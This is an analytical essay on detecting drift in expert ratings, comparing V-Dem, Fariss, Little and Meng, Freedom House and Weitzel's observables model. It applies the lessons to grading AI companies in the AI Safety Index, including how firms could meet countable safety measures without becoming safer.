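Equation 8 of the 2026 working paper has β where this derivation has β². With β, the estimate would be (−2 + 0.5)/(1 + 2 + 0.5), or about −0.43. If x in that equation meant the perception multiplied by β, the numerator would be correct, but the denominator would still need the squares. This looks like a misprint. It shouldn't affect V-Dem's scores, because the published code works directly from the grade probabilities and doesn't use equation 8.

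### The shift that ratings cannot reveal

The thresholds and the trait affect the probability of a grade only through the gap between them, τ − z, so raising both by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged.

V-Dem gives each coder one set of thresholds for all years. Suppose that between two editions every coder's thresholds rise by 0.3 while the trait stays where it was. The gap becomes

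(τ + 0.3) − z = τ − (z − 0.3)

The right-hand side describes coders who kept their old thresholds and rated a case that was 0.3 lower on the trait. Because the model holds the thresholds at τ, it fits the new ratings best when its estimate of the trait is 0.3 lower.

The priors don't solve this. With the two coders in the last example and a prior fixed at zero, a shift of 0.3 in the thresholds would lower the estimate by only 0.24, but the same prior would shrink a real decline just as much. V-Dem's actual prior would reduce the effect of the shift even less, because it is centred on the raw average, which falls when coders become stricter. Letting everyone's thresholds change each year wouldn't help either, because a fall of 0.3 in the trait, a rise of 0.3 in the thresholds, and any mixture of the two would fit the ratings equally well.

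The model handles drift better when only one coder drifts. If one of five becomes stricter, that coder's ratings fall while the others' stay the same, so the model lowers its estimate of the coder's reliability and gives the coder less weight. V-Dem also compares each coder's newest ratings with those predicted from the coder's past habits and colleagues' ratings, which may reveal a coder who is drifting alone. But if four of the five become stricter, the fifth looks unreliable for keeping to the old standard. Marquardt and Pemstein warn that "experts who make similar and consistent errors will reliably agree".

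Little and Meng reach the same result with a simpler model, in which each coder's score is a sum of three parts:

score = true level + common shock + individual error

The common shock is whatever moves all the coders' scores together, so a rise of 0.3 in everyone's thresholds is a common shock of −0.3. Subtracting one year from another gives

change in score = real change + change in common shock + change in individual error

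Averaging over many coders shrinks the last term but not the second. A constant shock cancels out when scores are compared over time, so coders who are always too harsh by the same amount can still measure change correctly. No measurement model can remove a shock that changes, because a change in the shock affects the scores exactly as an equal change in the true level would.

Little and Meng work out three ways the shock could change. The first is better reporting. Suppose 70% of the relevant facts about a government are favorable, and coders hear all of those but only half of the unfavorable ones. Then 82% of what they hear is favorable. If reporters later expose everything, that share falls to 70%. Coders who take the news at face value will record a decline in a government that has not changed, though in this case the later rating is accurate and the earlier one was too high.

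The second way is a change in what coders consider important. If an AI company scores 0.8 for testing and 0.2 for security, a coder who weights them equally gives it 0.50 overall. That score falls to 0.38 if a well-publicized theft leads the coder to put 70% of the weight on security. Little and Meng note that specific questions, like V-Dem's, limit this effect. The AI Safety Index is more exposed to it because its reviewers choose their own weights within a domain.

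The third is wishful or gloomy thinking. In Little and Meng's model, a coder's wish to believe something distorts the rating in proportion to the coder's uncertainty, measured as variance. A change of mood should therefore move answers to vague questions more than answers to clear ones, which can be tested.

### Tests on simulated coders

Real ratings can't be used to test whether a model recovers the truth, because nobody knows the truth independently of the ratings. Marquardt and Pemstein therefore simulated coders whose true values were known. They took the average real ratings of political killings as the true values, assigned each simulated coder the same countries and years as a real one, and generated grades. The coders' reliability ranged from equal in some conditions to so varied in the most extreme that about 18% tended to give better grades to worse cases. Their thresholds followed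 seven patterns, ranging from complete agreement to large individual differences.

That made 21 conditions, which they ran three times each. They compared plain averages with six item response models and with Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, an older method of correcting for differences in how people use a scale. They measured success by the average squared distance between the estimates and the true values.

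The model that gave each coder their own thresholds and reliability did about as well as a plain average when the coders differed little, but much better when they differed a lot. Allowing for reliability helped especially where reliability varied most. The main exception was when some coders were far stricter than others by the same amount at every threshold. In that case, a simpler model with a single strictness figure for each coder did better than one with separate thresholds.

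Marquardt and Pemstein repeated the exercise with more bridging and with none. More bridging improved every method and often made the choice between them matter less. Without bridging, the item response models still outperformed plain averages, but their errors remained substantial when thresholds differed greatly.

On the real ratings of political killings, the six models' scores correlated with the plain averages at between 0.89 and 0.99. A measurement model therefore changes some countries' scores and rankings noticeably but leaves most of the overall pattern unchanged.

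These results are good evidence that the model can correct differences between coders, but they don't show whether it can correct drift, because every simulated coder kept the same thresholds for all years. The simulations also assumed that a coder is equally reliable on every case. Marquardt and Pemstein call this assumption problematic, since a coder probably knows some countries and periods better than others.

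### Fariss and the changing standard for human rights

To separate drift from real change, a model needs at least one measure whose standard stays fixed. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, built such a model to address a similar puzzle. Researchers measure political repression partly by coding the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The resulting scales showed almost no improvement in 35 years, although electoral democracy had spread and monitoring had improved.

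Fariss argues that the reports had become stricter because monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. The State Department's report on Guatemala, for example, had 329 words on torture in 1981 and 3,669 in 2001. A widely used scale coded torture there as frequent in both years, though the second code was based on far more information. Courts' standards rose too. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment might count as torture in future.

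The model combines 13 indicators. Eight come from the annual reports, and five record extreme events such as genocide, mass killings and political executions. Its equation has the same form as V-Dem's, with indicators in the place of coders and a logistic curve, which is also S-shaped, in the place of Φ:

Pr(level k) = F(αₜₖ − βθ) − F(αₜ,ₖ₋₁ − βθ)

Here θ is a country's respect for human rights in year t, β is how closely the indicator follows it, and the α are the indicator's thresholds. The indicators based on reports get new thresholds every year, so their α are indexed by t, while the event records keep the same thresholds throughout.

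The fixed thresholds solve this problem. If every country's θ rose by 0.3 in one year, the yearly thresholds for the reports could rise to match, and the model would fit the reports as well as before. But the thresholds for mass killings can't move, so the model would fit those records worse unless killings had really become rarer. When Fariss fitted the model, he found that respect for human rights had improved.

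The conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that researchers recorded mass killings by the same standard throughout. Fariss defends this by arguing that mass killings are hard to miss and that the researchers revise old entries when new evidence appears, whereas Amnesty and the State Department never revise old reports. The flat trend could be right only if the people recording mass killings had become steadily more lenient, which seems unlikely.

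The other assumption is that massacres, torture and political imprisonment all reflect a single trait, so that fewer massacres are evidence of less repression overall. This is harder to accept, because a government can replace one kind of abuse with another. Fariss cites the Philippines, where the authorities began to make opponents disappear to avoid scrutiny of other violations.

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, challenge this part of the model. (Cingranelli helped create one of the scales that Fariss considers affected by changing standards.) They replaced all the data on lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got an identical improving trend. When they relaxed the assumptions so that every indicator could have a similar effect on the scores, the improvement disappeared. They conclude that the model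 depends heavily on rare mass killings.

Fariss, in a *Supplementary Appendix* to a later defence of the model, says the charge of heavy weighting is untrue because the event records enter the old and new models in the same way, and the models differ only in whether the thresholds for the reports can change. This is correct about the weights, β, but it doesn't answer the experiment with random numbers. An indicator whose thresholds can move freely every year can only show which countries are worse than others in that year, so evidence of whether the world as a whole is improving has to come from the indicators with fixed thresholds.

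The alternative, letting the report-based scales affect the trend, requires assuming that their standards held reasonably steady, which Fariss disputes. So the disagreement is less about statistics than about which records kept a constant standard, and whether massacres and lesser abuses rise and fall together. Choosing which thresholds to hold fixed also takes judgment. In the appendix, Fariss also fixes the thresholds for two report-based scales, one on political imprisonment and one on ill-treatment and torture. The imprisonment scale itself shows improvement, so fixing its thresholds supports the upward trend.

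### What a model would add to an AI panel

In some ways the AI Safety Index suits a measurement model better than V-Dem does. If each reviewer grades every company in a domain, as the Future of Life Institute describes, bridging within that domain is complete. Within a single edition, there is therefore little need for the correction that matters most to V-Dem, which is for groups of coders who never rate the same country.

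A model could still give the margins of uncertainty that the institute doesn't publish, and it would handle the bottom of the scale better. The institute's average counts every F as 0. A measurement model would treat an F only as evidence that a company is below the reviewer's lowest threshold, so the estimate for a company with only Fs would have a wide margin on the lower side.

The panel is too small to support much more than that. Suppose five reviewers each grade nine companies in a domain, giving 45 grades. The scale from F to A has 12 grades, separated by 11 thresholds. If each reviewer has personal thresholds, the model has 55 thresholds to estimate, and the reviewers' reliabilities and the companies' true values bring the total to 69 unknowns. The results would then depend mostly on the priors. A model with one strictness figure per reviewer and shared spacing between the grades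 has 30 unknowns, which is more realistic.

Estimates of reliability would be weak in either case. Even if we knew the true quality of all nine companies and had to allow only for a reviewer's constant strictness, the standard 95% interval for that reviewer's typical error would run from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate. Since a reviewer's weight depends on the square of that error, the highest plausible weight would be about eight times the lowest. In practice, we could compare a reviewer's grades only with those of the other reviewers, so the estimate would be even less certain. For a panel this small, equal weights are probably safer than estimated ones.

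Two features of the index also conflict with the model's assumptions. First, all the reviewers read the same grading sheets. If a sheet leaves out a company's testing program, everyone grades the company too low, and the model would treat their agreement as evidence that the low grade was right. Second, reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain differently. Pemstein and colleagues say that their model largely assumes away any systematic bias that thresholds don't capture, so a reviewer who gave unusual weight to outside testing, for example, would look unreliable even if those priorities were sensible.

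A model would help most clearly when the panel's membership changes. V-Dem faced an extreme case when it added ratings for the years before 1900, because many of the new historical coders were more generous than the existing ones. It could tell because it had also asked the historical coders to rate 1900 to 1920, which the existing coders had already rated. V-Dem uses the average difference over those years to shift the historical coders' contribution to the prior. The Future of Life Institute gets a similar comparison automatically, since a new reviewer grades the same companies as the returning ones. If the new reviewer's grades are half a letter higher for every company, a model can estimate that leniency and correct for it.

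That correction makes one edition comparable with the next only if the returning reviewers have kept the same standards. If all six had become half a letter stricter since the last edition, a newcomer who used the panel's old standards would look half a letter too lenient. The model would then lower the newcomer's grades, even though they were the only ones still comparable with the previous edition.

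A model like Fariss's would need indicators that are coded the same way over time and measure the same trait as the grades. The index's benchmark results and signatures come close to meeting the first condition but not the second, because a company can sign every code of practice and still assess its risks poorly. Six of eight companies got lower letters for Risk Assessment in Summer 2026. Without an indicator that meets both conditions, V-Dem's model could no more explain that drop than an average could. Its estimates would show that the companies' risk assessment had deteriorated even if only the reviewers had changed.

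## Comparing expert scores with countable facts

A change in experts' standards should not affect a fact that anyone can look up. So if expert scores fall while such facts hold steady, either the experts have become stricter or things have got worse in ways the facts don't capture. Little and Meng built their study on this comparison, checking whether countable indicators showed the same trend as expert scores. They kept the two separate, whereas Fariss put both kinds of record into one model.

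### What Little and Meng counted

In the dispute over measuring democracy, countable indicators such as the winner's share of the vote are called "objective". V-Dem's question about whether an election was free and fair doesn't qualify, because informed people can disagree about whether the election's flaws were "fundamental" or "largely unintentional". On V-Dem's expert questions, coders rating the same case typically differ from the group's average by 20% to 25% of the scale, or almost a full point out of four.

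Little and Meng use a fairly narrow definition of democracy, centred on free and fair elections whose losers accept the result. They therefore look mainly at whether incumbents still lose. Incumbents almost never lost in the early nineteenth century, but by the 2000s they lost about a third of the time. Because countries vote in different years, Little and Meng take each country's latest election from the past six years and average across countries. The share of elections that incumbent parties lost rose between 1980 and 2000 and has shown no clear trend since.

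Most of the other indicators also give little sign of decline.

| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Winner's share of presidential votes and of legislative seats | Fell over the whole period, so winners became less dominant |
| Ruling party's years in power | Rose because of a few very old ruling parties, such as China's; roughly flat if capped at 20 years |
| Executive controls every lawmaking chamber | True of over 70% of countries before the 1990s; crept back up to about 55% around 2010 |
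| Multiparty competition, from 0 to 1 | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then held steady |
| Suspended elections, broken term limits and opposition boycotts | Rare, and stable for 20 years |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal | Spread after the Cold War, then flat or still rising slightly |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

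Leaders can ignore a constitutional term limit, so Little and Meng also looked at what happened when leaders reached one. This happened 234 times between 2000 and 2018. Leaders made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases (26%) and succeeded in 34. Every attempt took place in an authoritarian or hybrid regime, and the rate shows no clear trend. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng's later reply to their critics, adds that attempts peaked in 2006, before most scholars had taken up the subject.

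The original study scales 12 indicators from 0 to 1 and averages them into an index. They cover the right to vote, winners' vote and seat shares, the ruling party's time in office, two ratings of how competitive elections are, incumbent losses, multiparty competition, violations of the election process and the three constitutional rules. The index leaves out the counts of journalists because the records start late and most countries have none in most years. After 2000 the index kept rising slowly while the averages from V-Dem and Freedom House slipped, and in 2020 it was close to its highest level. It was also roughly flat over 20 years among democracies and among autocracies, so gains in one group were not hiding losses in the other.

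When countries are weighted by population, however, the index falls noticeably from about 2018. Most of that fall disappears if India and China are left out. Knutsen and colleagues report that China's score dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 in 2018, when the country abolished presidential term limits. China has about 18% of the world's people, so this change alone would lower the weighted average by about 0.045. The index had until then given a one-party state a perfect score, which is a problem in itself and one that V-Dem's researchers emphasized.

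### Why subtle abuses should still win elections

Little and Meng's best argument is that even subtle abuses of power should affect election results. A government that bullies broadcasters or fills the election commission with loyalists usually does so to stay in power, and we can see whether it succeeds even though the abuse itself may be hard to see. If leaders around the world had become better at subtle abuse, they should be winning more often and by larger margins, but they aren't.

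The argument also applies to leaders who switched to subtle methods because blatant ones had become too hard to get away with. If abuse is harder to get away with, there should be less of it overall. Little and Meng cite research by the political scientist Milan Svolik showing that the share of democratic breakdowns caused by executive takeovers rather than military coups grew from about half in the 1970s to about 90% more recently. This change in method is compatible with a fall in the total number of breakdowns.

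The argument could fail if governments became less popular and cheating only made up for the votes they lost. Little and Meng raise this possibility but know of no evidence for it. The argument could also fail if voters punish leaders who attack democratic institutions, because the attacks would then do damage without winning elections.

A statistical weakness seems more serious. Suppose 150 countries hold elections and a third of incumbents lose, for 50 losses in total. If 30 of those governments rig the system well enough to halve their chance of losing, the expected number of losses drops to 45, but chance alone typically moves that number by about six. Successful abuse in 30 countries could therefore go unnoticed in a single round of elections. Several rounds together would be more informative, as would vote shares, which register smaller changes than wins and losses do. The evidence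 counts strongly against a large worldwide surge in successful abuse, but only weakly against erosion in a few dozen countries. In their reply, Little and Meng accept that studies of global averages, including their own, usually don't address uncertainty.

Little and Meng also calculate that if coders had wrongly marked ten countries down by a fifth of the scale, the world average would fall by only 0.01. They argue from this that a few miscoded countries can't explain much. But the same arithmetic applies to ten countries that really did decline, so a flat world average is compatible with serious losses in places such as Hungary and Venezuela, where Little and Meng agree that backsliding has occurred.

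### The V-Dem researchers' objections

Knutsen and colleagues compared the 12-part index with V-Dem's electoral index, which also runs from 0 to 1. The two had a moderate correlation of 0.56 where V-Dem's score was below 0.4, but only 0.16 where it was 0.4 or higher. So among reasonably democratic countries, the score on one index barely predicts the score on the other.

One cause is that the top category of many indicators is easy to reach. On the seven-point scale for legislative elections, the first five levels describe countries where the opposition holds no seats. A country gets the top score once its largest party has less than 75% of them. A government could jail its rivals, increase its share of seats from 52% to 74%, and still get the top score. Knutsen and colleagues find similar scaling problems in eight of the 12 indicators.

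Some of the results look absurd. China has a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four of the indicators have data for China and all four are easy to satisfy. Turkey gets its highest score, 0.95, in 1980, the year of a military coup.

Little and Meng answer that they never meant the index to score individual countries, only to follow the world trend. This deals well with the complaint about noise, because one election result is weak evidence about one country's democracy, but the noise shrinks in an average of 150 countries. Their answer is poor on the complaint about easy top marks, though. If nearly every country already has full marks for multiparty competition, and keeps them while its elections become less fair, the average will not show the decline however many countries it includes.

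Missing data cause a similar dispute. At least a quarter of the indicators are missing in 43% of country-years, and at least half are missing in 11%. Knutsen and colleagues found that gaps were more common where V-Dem's score was falling, so countries in decline tend to drop out of the averages. Little and Meng reply that the gaps often come from dictatorships that hold no elections, for which their index was never very informative. Knutsen and colleagues' test relies on the disputed V-Dem scores, but a uniform tightening of standards would lower every country's score alike, so it couldn't explain why gaps are more common where scores fell.

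The V-Dem researchers also question whether countable measures are "objective". Someone has to decide how to count independent members of parliament, or which round of an election to use. In the dataset that supplies the figures on incumbent losses, two coders agreed between 58% and 98% of the time depending on the question, and 83% on average. The meaning of a fact can also vary. Ecuador's president Rafael Correa removed term limits to seek a third term, while Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them as part of centralizing power.

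Little and Meng find this objection puzzling, because V-Dem makes the same distinction in its codebook. Research assistants code its factual variables, country experts code the rest, and the measurement model assumes that only the experts make errors. Both sides have a point, but disagreement between two coders is a different problem from drift in the standard they apply. Comparisons over time need a stable standard, and a written rule about seat shares is less likely to change with the news than a coder's sense of what "free and fair" means, even if coders sometimes misapply the rule.

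Little and Meng also observe that none of their critics disputes the central finding that electoral competition has not declined. The critics disagree with them about how much can be concluded from it.

### Freedom House and the fall in civil liberties

Freedom House's own ratings support that finding. Gorokhovskaia, who directs research at Freedom House, replied for the organization in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. Freedom House's analysts score each country from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators, and the average total fell from around 62 out of 100 between 2002 and 2008 to 57.9 in 2022. But the ratings for elections hardly changed, and rose slightly between 2006 and 2015. The declines were mainly in freedom of expression, the rule of law and freedom of association.

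The simplest version of coder drift doesn't explain this well, because analysts who had become gloomier about everything should have marked elections down as well. But greater pessimism could have affected only the questions that leave more to judgment. Little and Meng expect specific questions to be less prone to bias than broad ones, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test, and it is harder to say how freely people can express themselves than who won an election. The pattern is consistent with both a real decline in liberties and this narrower kind of drift.

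Gorokhovskaia gives examples of counts that mislead. The Committee to Protect Journalists recorded 31 journalists killed in Russia before 2010 and six afterwards, which looks like progress, but independent Russian media now exist only outside the country. In Nicaragua, the committee recorded two journalists murdered since 1993 and two in prison. Those counts missed what the government did in 2021, when it oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets and seized newspapers' ink and paper.

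To guard against loose impressions, Freedom House changes a score only if the analyst can point to an event or the end of a gradual process, the change has happened rather than only been proposed, and there is evidence of its effects. These rules are sensible, but they do little to stop better reporting from lowering scores. When journalists uncover more abuses, more cases meet all three conditions, even if the government behaves as it always did. Gorokhovskaia also says that 72% of analysts in 2022 were outside the United States, which makes it less likely that American worries drove the scores, though a worldwide mood could still have done so.

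The Democratic Erosion project offers another check by logging individual events such as crackdowns, attacks on courts and pro-democracy protests. It has nearly 6,000 events from 143 countries. In Turkey, V-Dem's index and Little and Meng's moved together until about 2012, then V-Dem's fell steeply while the other stayed flat. The number of recorded events jumps in 2013, when the police violently put down protests, and again in 2016, when the government answered a failed coup with mass arrests. Nothing in Little and Meng's 12-part index would register either event. In Brazil, the two indices moved in opposite directions from 2016. By 2020, V-Dem's was at its lowest since 2000 and Little and Meng's was at its highest.

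Such records are useful for explaining a disagreement about one country. They are less useful for settling the world trend, because researchers find the events in news and other reports, and the amount of reporting can change over time. Little and Meng show that the number of logged events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. The expert scores changed far less, so heavier reporting probably accounts for some of the rise.

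### Predicting the experts' scores from facts

Weitzel and three colleagues used countable facts without choosing the weights themselves. They collected 26 observable facts, including seat and vote shares, changes of government, the right to vote, and whether elections took place. They then trained a random forest to predict the experts' scores from these facts. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by simple questions, such as whether the two largest parties won over 60% of the vote. Two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed the V-Dem reply.

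The training data covered 167 countries in the years before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding. Weitzel and colleagues then gave the model the facts for later years to estimate the scores experts would have given under their old standards. If the actual score is lower, either the standards have changed or something outside the 26 facts has got worse.

| Year | V-Dem actual | V-Dem predicted | Polity actual | Polity predicted | Freedom House actual | Freedom House predicted |
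|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.657 | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.563 |
| 2005 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2017 | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.707 | 0.709 | 0.555 | 0.652 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | no data | 0.688 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

The predictions for Polity closely match its actual scores until its data end in 2018. V-Dem's actual average fell by 0.037 between 2012 and 2022, while the prediction rose by 0.009. After 2017 both fell, the actual score by 0.027 and the prediction by 0.011. So the facts can account for about 40% of V-Dem's decline since 2017 and none of the smaller decline between 2012 and 2017. The gaps are small, though, and only the last few lie outside the model's margin of uncertainty.

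Freedom House's scores, by contrast, diverge from the predictions after 2005, and by 2022 the gap is 0.115. Weitzel and colleagues suspect a change in procedure. For its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions and its coding guidelines, and increased the number of analysts from 14 to 23 (it later reached 128). The model also shows an earlier break in the 1990s, around the time Raymond Gastil, for many years the only coder, left the project. These results come closer than any others in the comparison to showing a change of standards. The likely cause is a change in the questions and the panel, which could shift scores without any change in the experts' mood. The AI Safety Index also changes its questions and panel between editions.

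The results hardly changed when Weitzel and colleagues ended the training period in 2005 or 2010, or when they removed the most influential facts one at a time. They also tested whether a model trained on a period of progress can detect a reversal, and it predicted the downturns between the world wars and in the 1970s well. This is only partly reassuring, because many democracies in those periods ended in coups and cancelled elections, which show up immediately in the 26 facts. The test doesn't show that the model would detect gradual curbs on the courts and the press.

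Weitzel and colleagues reply, much as Little and Meng do, that a serious attack on the press should help the ruling party at the next election, so its effect would show up in the countable facts only after a delay. They also list the countries that V-Dem's experts now rate well below the prediction, among them Hungary, India, Turkey, Thailand and the Philippines. Real but subtle erosion would produce gaps in a handful of countries, as would a flood of alarming news about them, but a uniform shift in standards would not.

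One article concludes that the headline should perhaps be stasis instead of backsliding. Little and Meng complain that it also claims evidence of backsliding, based on a decline within its own margin of uncertainty. Their complaint is fair, and stasis fits the numbers better.

The general method was published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in April 2026 as *Measuring electoral democracy with observables*. It takes few resources to update and covers more countries than any existing index. But it can't help much with the biggest recent change in V-Dem's scores, the fall in the American score in 2025. According to a press release on idw, a German science news service, V-Dem's experts rate a country's elections only in years with national elections, so the American election ratings did not change in 2025. The whole fall came from other indicators, such as oversight by Congress,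 that have no direct equivalent among the 26 facts. The 2026 midterm elections will give both methods new data.

In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) used AI models instead of experts to code V-Dem's indicators. As the title suggests, the models have leanings of their own.

### What makes a measure objective

Whether a countable fact is more objective than an expert score depends on what "objective" means. Crasnow notes that the word can describe a person who judges without personal involvement, a method that reliably produces good results, or an account that gets the world right. Little and Meng's worry about biased coders concerns the person, and V-Dem's statistical corrections improve the method, but unbiased coders and a reliable method don't guarantee that the score captures democracy. Knutsen and colleagues give the example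 of a rule that counts a country as democratic if its name includes the word "democratic". Every coder would apply the rule identically, but it would classify North Korea as a democracy.

Crasnow proposes judging a measure by how well it fits with theory, with observation and with successful research that uses it. She draws on the history of the thermometer. Scientists had to know how temperature, pressure and volume are related to calibrate a thermometer, but they needed a thermometer to find that out. They began with imperfect instruments and improved the theory and the instruments together. Democracy scores can be tested in a similar way against the finding that democracies don't go to war with one another. If a new measure implied that they often do, its makers would have to explain why.

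This advice is useful for deciding what an index should cover, but it doesn't help much with drift. If standards tighten slowly, research that relies on the scores may still fit together quite well. Crasnow says that her account neither vindicates V-Dem nor shows whether democracy has eroded. The test would be even harder to apply to an AI index, because there is no established finding, such as a link between a company's grades and its later accidents, for the grades to fit.

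### Counting what AI companies do

Researchers could likewise compare reviewers' grades of AI companies with facts about those companies. Four such facts are fairly easy to count, but each leaves out something important.

| Count | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Whether the company has published a safety framework | Whether the framework would ever stop a release |
| Share of new models that outsiders tested before release | How long they had, which version they tested, and whether the company acted on the results |
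| Days between a model's release and its safety report | What the report contains, and any risk from use inside the company before release |
| Reported incidents | Harm that nobody noticed or disclosed, and how many people use the product |

Even countable facts need coding rules. A coder has to know whether a preview for selected customers is a release, and whether a contractor on the company's payroll is an outsider. Election researchers agree 83% of the time after decades of practice, so an AI index should have two people code each fact and publish how often they agree. The count of frameworks can also reach its maximum too easily. Once every company has published one, the count can't show further progress, and it will fall only if a company withdraws its framework altogether.

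Little and Meng's argument about subtle abuse is weaker here. Leaders abuse power to win elections, which are frequent and public. A company that skimps on testing wants to release its model sooner or more cheaply, not to cause incidents, so the closest equivalent to an election win is probably a shorter gap between the end of training and the release. If companies were quietly testing less, that gap should shrink. But outsiders often can't measure it because companies don't always say when training ended. The gap could also shrink because testing tools got faster.

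Weitzel and colleagues' method would have too little data if applied to the AI Safety Index. The index's four editions have given 30 overall scores, 21 of them before the latest edition. A model with 26 facts could fit those 21 scores perfectly and still fail to predict new ones. A model with one or two facts might work. There is also no period that everyone accepts as free of drift, since the first edition came out only in December 2024.

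### Counts can drift too

A count needs no expert opinion, but it depends on how hard people look. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Many of these flaws had presumably been in the software for years before a person or an AI model found them, so an index that counted recorded flaws would show a sharp fall in security in a year when searching improved.

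Clubic also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws still roughly doubled, because 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, while 1.4% of the 2025 total is less than 700. Software users have most reason to care about this number, because an unexploited flaw has not yet hurt them. Part of the increase could come from better detection of attacks, though. Three reasonable ways of counting the same events therefore give two alarming trends and one flat one, without any change in expert opinion.

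Incident counts for AI companies have the same weakness, and they also make honest companies look worse. Suppose Alder, one of the two invented companies, improves its monitoring and reports 30 incidents instead of ten, while Birch, which does little monitoring, reports two. Dividing by the number of users would correct for Alder's growth but not for its better monitoring. An index could instead count only incidents too serious to stay hidden, much as Fariss relied on mass killings. Such incidents are rare, so the count would fluctuate from year to year and be of little use for judging any one company.

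### Meeting the count without becoming safer

People also change their behavior when they know what others are counting. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a test for election fraud that examines the digits in reported results, because officials who invent numbers tend to favor certain digits. Once researchers had discussed the test in public, cheats could avoid detection by choosing digits at random, so the test became less useful as it became better known.

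An AI company could do well on all four measures with little effort and without lying. It could publish a framework that commits it to nothing, give outside testers two days with a model, or publish a safety report on release day that contains little detail. It could call a new model an update, so that no report is due, or define "incident" so narrowly that few events qualify.

The counts would then improve while careful reviewers' grades stayed the same or fell. Coder drift can produce the same gap. An example with Alder and Birch, which each release four models a year, shows how to tell the two causes apart. In the first year, outsiders test one of Alder's models for 20 days. An index then announces that it will count outside tests, and in the second year Alder has all four models tested for three days each. The share of its models tested rises from 25% to 100%, while total testing time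 falls from 20 days to 12. In both years, Birch has two models tested for 15 days each.

If the reviewers look at the details and keep the same standards, Alder's grade for outside testing falls and Birch's stays the same. If the reviewers have become stricter, Birch's grade falls too, so companies whose practices haven't changed serve as a control group. The timing of a change and the areas it affects also help distinguish gaming from drift. A company has no reason to start gaming an index before the list of what it counts is published, and it will concentrate on the items on that list. There is no reason for reviewers' standards to start drifting on that date, and stricter standards should also lower grades in areas where nothing is counted.

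The pattern is harder to interpret if the reviewers' priorities change. If they have just begun to care how much time testers get, they will lower Alder's grade but not Birch's. This looks like gaming by Alder, even though part of the change is in the reviewers, whose new priority is arguably an improvement. Birch's grade could also fall for a good reason, if the index rates whether testing is adequate and Birch's models have become more dangerous. Counting what the companies did cannot resolve these cases. That would take evidence about the reviewers, such as how they would now grade the testing Alder did in the first year.

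## Searching coders' own records for changing standards

V-Dem publishes its experts' individual ratings as well as the combined scores, so anyone can compare a single coder's ratings across editions. Knutsen and colleagues searched these ratings and scores for signs that the experts had become gloomier, as Little and Meng suspected. They found little or none, but their search would have missed some kinds of drift.

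### Four tests on V-Dem's records

Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index clearly fell in only 32 countries. It clearly rose in 11, and in more than 100 the 95% margin of uncertainty around the change included zero. If experts everywhere had become stricter, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. The declines were also uneven across indicators. In the declining countries, ratings for censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society often fell, while those for vote buying and the capacity of election authorities seldom did.

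A large worldwide shift in coders' standards would have produced a different tally, but a small one might not have. V-Dem's world average fell by only 0.037 over the same decade. If drift had lowered every country's score by that much, probably few of the individual drops would have counted as clear, and the tally would have been much the same.

Uniform drift can also change scores unevenly, because coders choose from only a few grades. Suppose every coder starts to require a tenth of a grade more on a question scored from 0 to 4. Only ratings that had barely passed a threshold would drop, so about one in ten would fall by a full grade. With five coders per country whose thresholds differ, no rating would change in 59% of countries, but two or more would fall in 8%, and those countries would seem to have a problem of their own.

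V-Dem's experts can also change their earlier ratings at each annual update. Knutsen and colleagues reasoned that if coders were becoming harsher, some would decide their earlier ratings had been too generous, and few would decide they had been too harsh. They compared the 2019 and 2023 editions on the 23 expert-coded indicators behind the electoral index. Less than 1.4% of experts had changed their scores for any variable, and the changes did not lean toward pessimism.

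But a coder can grow stricter without changing her old ratings. Suppose an expert gave a country's press a 3 for 2015, and by 2023 she would give the same conditions a 2. If she leaves the 2015 rating alone, her ratings show a decline even though conditions haven't changed. Changing the 2015 rating to a 2 would remove this false decline, so the coders who create one are those who don't revise. The low revision rate also suggests that experts rarely change old ratings for any reason, perhaps because it takes time and means admitting a mistake.

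Knutsen and colleagues next examined every country's one-year changes in the electoral index over the past century. They expected that a shared bias would make these changes more alike. By three measures of spread, the changes have if anything become less alike, and the average change is tiny.

Measures of spread can't reveal a shift that affects every country equally, though. If three countries change by −0.02, 0 and +0.02, and stricter coders take another 0.004 off each, the changes become −0.024, −0.004 and +0.016. The average falls, but the changes are as far apart as before. A fall of 0.037 over ten years is less than 0.004 a year, which also counts as tiny. A sudden shock would show up in the averages, but a slow tightening of standards could account for the entire decline and still pass the test.

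Disagreement between coders is another clue, because if some had become gloomier and others hadn't, their ratings should have moved apart. Knutsen and colleagues compared a fairly factual question, whether any opposition party or candidate boycotted an election, with a much vaguer one, whether the election was free and fair overall. Disagreement about boycotts followed no pattern, but coders disagreed more about fairness in recent years, in less democratic countries, in countries with more freedom of expression, and in cases with more coders.

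That result could reflect partial drift on the vaguest questions, or recent elections could be harder to judge because facts are still coming out. Knutsen and colleagues themselves call disagreement a weak signal of bias. If every coder became stricter by the same amount, disagreement might not change.

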